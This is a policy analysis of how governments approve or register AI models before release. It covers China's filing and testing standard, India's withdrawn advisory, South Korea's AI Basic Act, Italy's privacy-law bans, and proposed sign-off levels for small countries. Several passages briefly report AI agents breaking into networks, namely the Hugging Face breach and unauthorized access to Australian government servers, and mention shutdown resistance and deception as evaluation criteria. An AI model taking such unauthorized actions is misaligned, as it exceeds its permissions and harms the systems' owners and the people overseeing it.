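Suppose a company in Shanghai has fine-tuned an open model and wants to launch a public chatbot. It applies to Shanghai's cyberspace office by submitting a security self-assessment, its user agreement, the rules its staff used to label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, describes how to do the self-assessment. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's research center CSET, lists 31 types of risk that the company must test for. The company needs at least 2,000 questions to test the chatbot's answers, plus 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It then draws samples from these questions.

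| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 checked by software | At least 90% |
| Chatbot refuses what it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Chatbot answers what it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops the company from passing with a chatbot that refuses every question. The test must include questions on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects, so the chatbot cannot avoid these topics.

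The company must also check its training data. If more than 5 percent of a source's content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use that source. After filtering, the company must manually check a sample of 4,000 items, and at least 96 percent must pass.

The company writes its own test questions, so it could train the chatbot to do well on them. The provincial office therefore normally runs its own tests before forwarding the application to the CAC, which also reviews the application and decides whether to accept the filing.

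The Interim Measures set no deadline for this decision. Consultants commonly estimate three to six months, but the CAC publishes no average. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed its first attempt without being given a clear reason, and that the whole process took months.

Apple may have waited longer, almost 13 months. Its Shanghai company completed the filing for Apple Intelligence on July 8, 2026, according to IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026). The filing number contains what looks like a date, June 16, 2025, which may be when the application entered the system.

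Once the CAC accepts the filing, the company gets a filing number and a place on a public list. The company must display the model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on the product's details page. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed the generative AI filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

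According to MLex, the first of these figures rose by 446 in 2025, to 748 at the end of the year. The CAC therefore accepted more filings in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) notes that these totals count neither models nor companies.

### What the assessment measures

The 31 risks fall into five groups, and the standard sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

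| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 |
| Wrong or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so a company with a bank of 2,000 can choose the subjects of the other 870. Political content is only part of the test, and even the "socialist core values" group includes risks that would concern any government, such as promoting terrorism or violence. Three risks in that group are plainly political: inciting subversion of the state, harming the national interest or image, and undermining national unity or social stability. "False and harmful information" can also be political if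 officials decide what is false.

Other parts of the standard give political content more weight. The list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords must include 200 for each "socialist core values" risk and 100 for each type of discrimination, but there is no minimum for the other groups. The set of questions a chatbot must refuse also has to cover these two groups.

None of the 31 risks is about help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or about a model that escapes its developer's control. A question about making nerve gas could count as a danger to health or as legally prohibited content, but the standard does not require companies to include one in their tests. The tests also examine what a model writes, not actions like those of OpenAI's agents that led to the Hugging Face breach. A chatbot could therefore score 100 percent on all three tests and still break into another company's network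 when given the right tools.

The standard does require some ordinary security measures. Developers must audit their code, check the model for backdoors and separate the computers they use for training from those that serve customers. These precautions are useful, but they do not test whether a model is dangerous.

CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models. The standard requires a company to repeat its internal assessment after an important update, but the CAC recorded only one change to an existing filing in September and October 2026. The CAC may therefore know little about how some filed services have changed since it tested them.

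### What falls outside the system

The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Han Kun (2023) notes that the final text excludes research and internal applications. A Chinese developer could therefore train the country's most capable model and use it to write code for its own staff without filing anything under the Measures. It also would not have to file if it offered the model only to customers in Brazil.

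China checks a service before the public can use it but pays little attention to training. The EU's approach is almost the reverse. It starts with notice of a large training run and requires no approval before release. Neither approach alone covers both a dangerous model in a laboratory and a harmful product on the market.

The system also has a gap for open models. It is unclear whether a developer provides a "service" by publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. A company that builds a public chatbot in China on those weights has to file, but the original developer may never have to.

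### Why developers comply

China's fines are low for a large company. A company that fails to file an algorithm can be fined between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). For most penalties, the Interim Measures refer to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, which legislators amended in October 2025. Since January 2026, that law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) on companies and 1 million yuan on responsible managers. The largest fines are for especially serious failures to secure networks or remove prohibited content, and a missing filing alone is unlikely to lead to one.

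The example developer, with $40 billion in annual revenue, earns $1.5 million in about 20 minutes. But the authorities can also suspend a service, which would cost the developer about $330 million a month if it earned a tenth of its revenue in China. The violation is also hard to hide, because competitors, customers and app stores can see that a public service has no filing number.

App stores and other online platforms do part of the enforcement. In August 2023, shortly before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 generative AI apps from its Chinese store. In 2025 Shanghai authorities directed 15 platforms, including the social network Xiaohongshu and the shopping platform Pinduoduo, to remove unfiled AI products, unauthorized face and voice cloning tools, and related advertising. By June the platforms had removed more than 2,700 AI agents that broke the rules and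 acted against more than 1,400 accounts, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*.

The first phase of a national campaign in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (July 2026). This total shows that the authorities do act, but not how many of the products lacked a filing and how many broke other rules.

The Interim Measures also apply to foreign companies that serve users in China. If a foreign service breaks Chinese law, the CAC can have network operators block it, although some users get around the block with software that disguises their location. Blocking also puts no pressure on a developer that has already decided not to operate in China.

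A foreign company usually needs a Chinese entity to apply on its behalf, which gives the authorities someone to hold responsible. The company may also have to change its product. Apple applied through its Shanghai company, and the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence will include Alibaba's Qwen model, according to IT之家.

### Reports after launch

A filing shows how a service behaved before launch, so China has separate rules for incidents. Under the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Since late 2025, most network operators must also report larger cybersecurity incidents to the provincial office within four hours of learning of them, compared with 15 days in California.

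A technical guide issued in September 2025 adds specific reporting triggers for generative AI. According to Mondaq, it covers serious incidents such as large data leaks and grave violations of "socialist core values". Providers should report these incidents immediately if they happen five times in 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or could harm society, a condition vague enough to cover almost any embarrassing answer.

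These rules might not have covered the Hugging Face breach if it had happened in China. The victim would probably have had to report an attack on its systems. The developer's duty is less clear, because its agents were running in an internal test, not a public service.

Rules in force since July 15, 2026 also require a report from services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual companions. The provider must send a safety assessment to the provincial office before launch and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Significant technical changes and risks to national security also require a new assessment. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says that provincial offices review these assessments every year and that app stores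 must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing.

Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”* reports that this assessment is in addition to the generative AI filing and the algorithm filing, and that several leading apps planned to close their agent services on the day the rules took effect. The closures suggest that some companies preferred to withdraw or move a feature rather than bring it into compliance, but they do not show whether the closed services were harmful.

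### The official rationale and its critics

The CAC presents filing as a way to promote innovation and orderly use of generative AI. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua, gives similar reasons for the companion rules, along with national security, the public interest and the risk that users become emotionally dependent. Some of these reasons are hard to dispute, since more than 700 million people in China were using generative AI by June 2026, according to ABC Color, and a government has good reason to ask whether such services leak data or encourage self-harm.

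Critics object that the same procedure extends censorship from websites to AI models, and the standard gives them strong evidence. A chatbot must answer many questions about China's history and political system, but may not say anything that harms the "national image". Providers must also monitor what people type and suspend users who repeatedly enter prohibited content.

The complaint about delay is weaker but has some basis. Chinese developers came close to the international lead on some measures in 2025, as Mondaq notes, so filing has not stopped them. The research exemption also lets a developer keep training and testing while it waits. A delay of several months hurts small companies more, since a startup may have no other product to sell. An official deadline and written reasons for each rejection would help them without making the tests easier.

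### What would work without content control

The public list and the displayed filing number would be the easiest parts to copy. They let anyone spot an unapproved service, which is harder to do under California's law or the EU's AI Act. App stores and cloud companies could check the number before offering a model. The lighter registration is also worth copying, because a hospital that uses an approved model shouldn't have to repeat the developer's safety tests.

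A government could keep China's minimum sample sizes, official retesting and rule against excessive refusals, and replace the 31 risks with tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. This change would remove the main First Amendment obstacle in the United States, where a rule about what a model may say about politics would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

The pass marks would have to change as well. Under the 90 percent rule, a chatbot can give 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. That may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, but a model that gave working instructions for a biological weapon even once should fail.

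The government would also need a procedure for disputes. The rules could require it to decide each application within 60 days, explain any refusal in writing and let the developer appeal to a court. Officials should retest a model after a major update. For models used only in-house, the approval requirement would have to apply at training or internal use, because a rule that applies at public launch would not cover them.

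## Sign-off in countries that import AI models: India, South Korea and Italy

Most countries have no frontier developer. Their hospitals, banks and citizens use models trained in the United States or China by companies whose staff, computers and money are mostly abroad. These countries can still require local sign-off, which means approval, registration or a recognized assessment before a developer offers a model in their territory. India tried this with little legal authority. South Korea has a statute, but its fines are very small. Italy has used a privacy law that was not written for AI models.

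### India's two-week permission rule

In an advisory on March 1, 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any AI model that was unreliable or still under testing, according to LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India*. Platforms also had to label such models as fallible and warn users through a consent pop-up. Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) links the advisory to the coming national election and to an answer that Google's Gemini had given a journalist about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, which suggests that the government was not responding to a dangerous capability.

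The advisory had a weak legal basis. India's Information Technology Act of 2000 protects platforms from liability for what their users post, provided they take due care, and the ministry's rules explain what due care involves. Neither the Act nor the rules require a permit for AI models, and the ministry can't create that requirement through an advisory. The advisory also lacked most of what a permit system needs, such as a definition of "unreliable", a set of tests and a deadline for the government's answer. The ministry still had some leverage, because a platform that ignored the advisory might later have had to defend its protection from liability in court.

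Startup founders objected at once. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", as IPRMENTLAW (2024) reports. The junior minister responsible then said it was meant for large platforms, not startups, although the text did not include that distinction. On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory. The new version dropped the permission requirement but kept the labels, according to Saraf and Partners' *Advisory on AI Usage by Platforms and Intermediaries*.

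*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) treats the reversal as proof that the government can adapt quickly. That reading is generous, because a company that postponed a launch to ask for permission lost two weeks that a company ignoring the advisory did not, which gives both a reason to ignore the next one.

India has since relied mostly on guidance. By July 2026 it had nine instruments dealing with general-purpose AI, only one of them binding, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The binding one is a February 2026 amendment to the rules for online intermediaries. It requires intermediaries to report material involving certain offenses but sets no deadline, and those that don't act can lose their legal protection. None of India's five reporting provisions applies to the company that built the model.

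India's 2025 AI guidelines also propose a national incident database that companies could report to without fear of punishment. This resembles European aviation's approach, but it would do little to compel a foreign developer that has decided not to report.

### South Korea's representative and its small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces, took effect on January 22, 2026. Of the twenty jurisdictions in the mapping study, only South Korea and the EU have put binding duties on developers of general-purpose models.

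A foreign AI company must appoint a domestic representative if it passes any one of three tests, which the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, lists:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- at least one million daily users in Korea, on average, over the last three months of the year

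A company may also need a representative if the ministry has fined it for disobeying an order. The representative is legally responsible for responding to government inquiries and safety reports, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The example developer, with $40 billion in annual revenue, would need a representative, but a small laboratory that gives its model away might not, even if the model is highly capable.

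Article 32 of the Act sets duties for developers of the most capable models, which Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* calls high-performance AI. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's whole life, run a system for monitoring and handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. These duties apply only if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, is state of the art, and meets a test of how severe its risks are. A developer can therefore dispute any of the three conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would face the EU's heaviest duties but not Korea's.

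The Act requires developers to be able to handle incidents but not to report them, and neither the Act nor its enforcement decree provides a channel for reporting incidents to the ministry. Korea's only provision for reporting AI incidents is in its voluntary guidelines for the financial sector, under which financial companies should immediately tell their supervisor about AI incidents that could threaten the financial system. By summer 2026, the government was consulting on a notice that might close part of this gap for developers above the compute threshold.

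The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $21,000, which the example developer earns in 17 seconds. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for it: not telling users about AI, not appointing a representative, and disobeying a corrective order. Cooley adds a fourth, refusing an inspection. Neither list includes breaking the safety duties, so the ministry would first have to order the developer to comply and could fine it only for disobeying. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a dangerous service, but the maximum fine for ignoring that order is also $21,000.

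The ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally not impose these fines or open investigations. Corrective orders are also suspended, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* calls the framework "largely an empty shell" and predicts that meaningful oversight will come from other laws.

That criticism is fair for the fines but too harsh on the representative requirement, because the ministry will know whom to contact when something goes wrong. Korea could amend the law to raise the fines and set a deadline for reporting incidents, and the ministry would already have a list of representatives to notify.

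### How Italy stopped two chatbots with privacy law

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, enforces the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR covers companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people inside it, and it lets an authority restrict a company's use of personal data. A chatbot can't serve Italians without processing their data, so such a restriction works much like an order to switch the service off.

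On March 20, 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy. On April 11 the Garante agreed to lift the ban if OpenAI made specified changes, and ChatGPT returned at the end of the month. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the ban led within weeks to a new privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check.

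In November 2024 the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month information campaign, but a Rome court annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Ireland had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base in February 2024, which put Ireland's authority in charge under the GDPR. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before then. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that jurisdiction depends on when the authority takes its final decision, so the Garante should have handed the open case to Ireland.

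ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) says the procedural defeat amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. That is right about the fine, although the Garante was still considering an appeal in March 2026. But the judgment doesn't affect the 2023 ban, and the court accepted that the Garante acted lawfully in opening its case in January 2024. The Garante's emergency power worked before OpenAI had an Irish base. Other EU countries had also opened investigations but passed their files to Ireland's regulator, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

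The Chinese developer DeepSeek had no such base. On January 28, 2025, the Garante sent it questions. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. On January 30, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, with immediate effect. The order, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), cites violations including DeepSeek's failure to answer the main questions and to appoint a representative in the EU.

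According to the same order, the app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked and registered users could still log in. No court appears to have ruled on the order, and the ban was still in place in March 2026. DeepSeek did engage with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate investigation in January 2026 after the company agreed to warn users more clearly about false answers, according to PYMNTS's *Italy Closes Antitrust Probe Into DeepSeek After AI Disclosure Commitments* (2026).

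Italy's main advantage was speed, since in both cases it acted within days using an existing law. But privacy law is poorly suited to this purpose because it covers only personal data. The Garante would have no case if a model broke into a power company without touching anyone's personal data.

### What twenty jurisdictions require

The mapping study, a working paper from August 2026, shows how typical these three countries are. Between June 8 and July 30, five researchers searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU as a whole, for four things: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. They read the original texts with help from a language model, checked each entry by hand and asked outside experts to review the results. If a complete search found nothing, they recorded that as a finding.

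The method has limits. The researchers relied on machine translation for Korean, Hebrew, Arabic and German, and they left out defense and national security. They recorded what the texts require but not whether anyone complies. They built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, so the EU unsurprisingly appears the most complete.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* lists 27 provisions that impose or recommend incident reporting. Nine are addressed to the company that provides the model, and only three of those, all EU law, are binding and in force. In the rest of the sample, the duty falls on banks, online platforms, companies that use AI, or the government itself. The paper's explanation is that about four in five of the 144 public bodies it counts existed before they took on AI, and they put duties on the companies they already supervised.

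Nineteen of the 27 provisions set no consequence for failing to report, and only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but of these bodies, only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings.

However, companies may treat guidance as binding even when it has no legal force. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies read ministry guidance as an order. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignored the central bank's AI guidance would risk its license. A regulator with a lot of power over local companies can therefore influence a foreign developer through the developer's local customers, and a small country should use that influence.

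### Four levels of local sign-off

Suppose a country of ten million people wants to hold foreign developers accountable. The example uses a country outside the EU because EU law has the European Commission enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The example developer's revenue in this country is $10 per inhabitant a year, or $100 million, which is 0.25 percent of its total revenue. About $30 million of the $100 million is profit.

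The table shows four levels of sign-off, each including the duties of the levels listed above it. The costs are based on an assumed $150,000 a year per member of staff.

| Level | What the developer must do | Staff and yearly cost | Main sanction | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the regulator before offering a frontier model, and report incidents | 4 ($0.6 million) | Fines and exclusion from public contracts | Denying that it serves the country |
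| Registration | Appoint a domestic representative | 10 ($1.5 million) | Orders to app stores and payment firms | Selling through a foreign interface |
| Recognition | File an assessment made for another country | 20 ($3 million) | Orders to cloud providers and business customers | Supplying a different version |
| Full approval | Wait for a local decision | 50 ($7.5 million, plus computing) | Network blocking | Private networks and open weights |

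A statute requiring notice has to define when a foreign company is offering a model in the country, because the company may deny that it is, as DeepSeek did in its reply to Italy. The law should rely on facts that are hard to deny, such as local accounts, local payments or a minimum number of users, and it should not require a local office. It also needs a compute threshold, a list of reportable incidents and a deadline. Two lawyers, an engineer and an administrator could run the system, mostly by comparing the notices with the models people in the country visibly use.

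Ending public contracts is the easiest sanction to apply, because the government only has to stop buying. But a developer with no government customers and no local assets can ignore both that sanction and a fine, so notice alone works mainly with companies willing to cooperate.

**Registration.** A representative gives the authority someone to question, but a law firm that serves only as a local address can't pay a $50 million fine. The statute should also require a bank guarantee. Italy's case shows that this is practical, since OpenAI had to provide a guarantee for the full €15 million to suspend its fine while the court decided.

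Suppose the guarantee is $20 million and the maximum fine is one year's local revenue, or $100 million. If the example developer gains $10 million by hiding an incident and has a 20 percent chance of being caught, the expected fine is $20 million. If caught, the developer might leave the country instead of paying, but it would then lose the guarantee and $30 million in profit for each year it stayed away, or $80 million after two years. The expected cost of leaving is therefore $16 million, which is still more than the $10 million gain from hiding the incident.

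A much larger fine would not help in a market this small. The EU's $1.2 billion maximum would equal 40 years of the developer's profit in this country, and any company would leave rather than pay it.

If a developer refuses to register, the authority can order app stores to remove its app and payment firms to stop processing local subscriptions. Free users can still use the model through its website, as they did in Italy. A local company could also use an unregistered model through a foreign reseller's API. The best answer is to require local companies, which are under the courts' jurisdiction, to use only registered models.

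Under **recognition**, the country relies on another jurisdiction's assessment of a model, but neither the EU nor any American state certifies that a frontier model is safe. The country could instead ask for documents that developers prepare for other jurisdictions, such as the risk report that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice send to the AI Office, or the yearly audit that Illinois will require. The statute would list the foreign regulatory systems it accepts, let the regulator remove one that becomes lax, and protect the documents from disclosure.

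The twenty staff would include engineers who can spot what an evaluation leaves out. Their hardest job would be to check that the assessment covers the model on sale, since a developer could have one version assessed in Europe and supply a later one elsewhere. Each filing should therefore name the exact version, and a major update should require a new filing. If the developer doesn't file, the authority can order banks, hospitals and local cloud providers to stop using or hosting the model. The order to cloud providers won't affect a developer that serves the country from foreign data centers, but the developer will still lose the banks as customers.

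Under full approval, the developer can't offer the model until local officials sign off. If 20 frontier models arrive each year and reviewing each one takes ten specialists two months, the work takes 400 person-months, or about 33 specialists working full time. Managers, lawyers and security staff bring the total to around 50. The statute needs to provide for published tests, a deadline for each decision, written reasons and an appeal to a court.

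Hiring specialists would be harder than raising $7.5 million, which is 75 cents per inhabitant. Very few people can do this work, and the country would be competing for them with the developers. Portugal, which has slightly more than ten million people, shows how little an authority can enforce without enough of the right staff and procedures. In 2025 its data protection authority opened 3,201 cases and issued two fines totalling €47,000, PPC Land reports.

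Approval is also the easiest level to get around. Blocking a website doesn't stop people from using open weights they have already downloaded, and users can still reach the site through a virtual private network, which disguises their location. Blocking also cuts off people who depend on the service, so it should require a court order, granted only for a serious and continuing danger.

Registration is the sensible minimum for every frontier model in this country, with recognition for models used in hospitals, banks, power grids and government. The country shouldn't attempt full approval alone.

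### Developers may leave

Companies do sometimes withdraw services from a country. In August 2023 Meta began blocking news on its platforms in Canada, a country of 40 million, because a new law would have made it pay publishers. OpenAI also left Italy in 2023 but returned within about a month.

The outcomes probably differed because Canada asked for large payments every year, while Italy asked for changes that OpenAI could make quickly and use elsewhere. If a representative, a guarantee and the filings cost the example developer $500,000 a year, leaving would lose it 60 times as much, or $30 million in profit. It might still leave to discourage other countries from copying the law. That risk grows if each country creates its own forms, which is another reason to accept documents that developers have already written.

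Some countries' rules have little influence on developers even if the developers stay in the market. The mapping study cites an argument that developers can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, so a country with few requirements gets little from them. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's Code apply to the model itself and therefore protect users in other countries too. Switzerland seems to be relying on this. It has almost no rules of its own for general-purpose models, which an expert reviewer attributed to the reach of the EU's AI Act. This saves money, but it doesn't give the Swiss government a right to be told about incidents in Switzerland.

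### Trade agreements may forbid it

Trade law limits some of these demands. Under the trade agreement between the United States and South Korea, neither country may require the other's service suppliers to keep a representative office or be resident in order to supply services across the border. The Pacific trade agreement (CPTPP) has a similar rule. An American company could argue that Korea's requirement to appoint a domestic representative breaks the US-Korea agreement. Korea could answer that an agent who receives letters is not an office, and that its privacy law has required such agents since 2019. No trade tribunal appears to have decided the point.

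Most agreements allow exceptions for measures that are necessary to protect public order, human safety or privacy and do not discriminate. In 2005 the World Trade Organization's appeals body accepted that the United States could restrict online gambling to protect public morals. The United States still lost part of the case, because it had not shown that it applied the restrictions equally to American betting companies. A country without a frontier developer has to be careful to avoid discrimination, since every company it regulates is foreign. Its law should apply on the same terms to any local company that later crosses the threshold.

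To reduce the risk further, the law should have the authority ask for test results and incident records instead of source code, since several agreements restrict demands for source code. It should also let other countries seek recognition for their assessments. World Trade Organization rules on services let countries recognize each other's assessments as long as other countries get a fair chance to have theirs recognized too, so a rule that accepted only European documents would be hard to defend.

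### The United States may retaliate

American law lets the government impose tariffs on countries whose rules it considers unfair to American companies. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August he threatened to impose new tariffs and limit exports of advanced chips to countries that have digital taxes or regulations. A country that wants to build its own data centers would have to take the threat to limit chip exports seriously.

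Pressure can also start before a law is finished. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, raised "serious concerns" about Korea's draft decree, including its transparency duties and impact assessments (CCIA, 2025). In a joint statement with the United States in November 2025, Korea promised that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies.

A small country can reduce the risk of US retaliation. If it asks only for the incident reports that California, New York and Illinois already require, the US government can hardly call the demand anti-American. It can also apply the law equally to Chinese developers and act together with other countries, since tariffs on ten countries cost the United States more than tariffs on one. Some risk would remain, so a country that depends on the United States for its defense might reasonably settle for notice and wait to see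 how other countries fare.

### No small state can evaluate a frontier model alone

The first three levels don't require the country to evaluate anything. The objection does apply to the fourth, full approval, but countries can share that work. Medicines regulators in Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom already divide up the assessment of a new drug through the Access Consortium, and each country then makes its own decision.

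Five countries of ten million people each could jointly run the 50-person office described above, with each providing ten staff at a cost of $1.5 million a year. Together they would be a market of 50 million people, worth $150 million a year in profit to the example developer, so it would stand to lose five times as much if all five threatened to exclude it as if only one did. Each country should keep the right to suspend a model in its own territory while the others decide.

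The mapping study points to a less demanding first step, in which a country would record incidents using the categories in the EU's Code and share them with the AI Office, which has the power to act on them. According to the study, the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda in such arrangements. A small country should therefore keep its own power to ask questions rather than depend on the EU to ask them.

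### Australia's questions to OpenAI

Australia's 2026 inquiry into OpenAI's access to government systems is a useful test because Australia has none of the four levels. Its binding rules on general-purpose AI apply only to particular sectors, such as online safety, and its AI safety institute has no enforcement powers. The questions OpenAI must answer therefore depend on how it got access and who is asking.

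If OpenAI had access under a contract, the government is in a fairly strong position. It can cancel passwords the same day, use whatever audit rights the contract gives it, and refuse to buy again. Australia has put most of its effort into cases like this. Thirteen of its 25 evaluation provisions come from the state of New South Wales, whose framework requires government agencies to ask whether an AI system resists being shut down or shows signs of deception.

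If OpenAI's agents entered the government's servers without permission, the server logs would show some of what they did, but the records of what the agents were told and why they acted would be in California. OpenAI can refuse a minister's request for those records. A parliamentary committee can summon people in Australia, but it has no practical way to compel an executive in San Francisco to appear. The police can investigate unauthorized access but, as in California's case, they would probably have to show that a person knew what the agents were doing.

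Australia's privacy commissioner has the best enforcement powers. She can demand documents from foreign companies that do business in the country, and a court can impose penalties of A$50 million or more for serious violations. But, as in Italy, she can act only if personal information was involved. She could act if an agent read a patient database, but might not be able to if it mapped a tax office's defenses.

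Australia can therefore find out much about what happened on its own computers. It has no right to know whether the same model broke in elsewhere, what the developer's tests had shown, or whether the developer has fixed the cause. A registration law would let it ask a named representative these questions, with a deadline for answering and a fine for a false answer.
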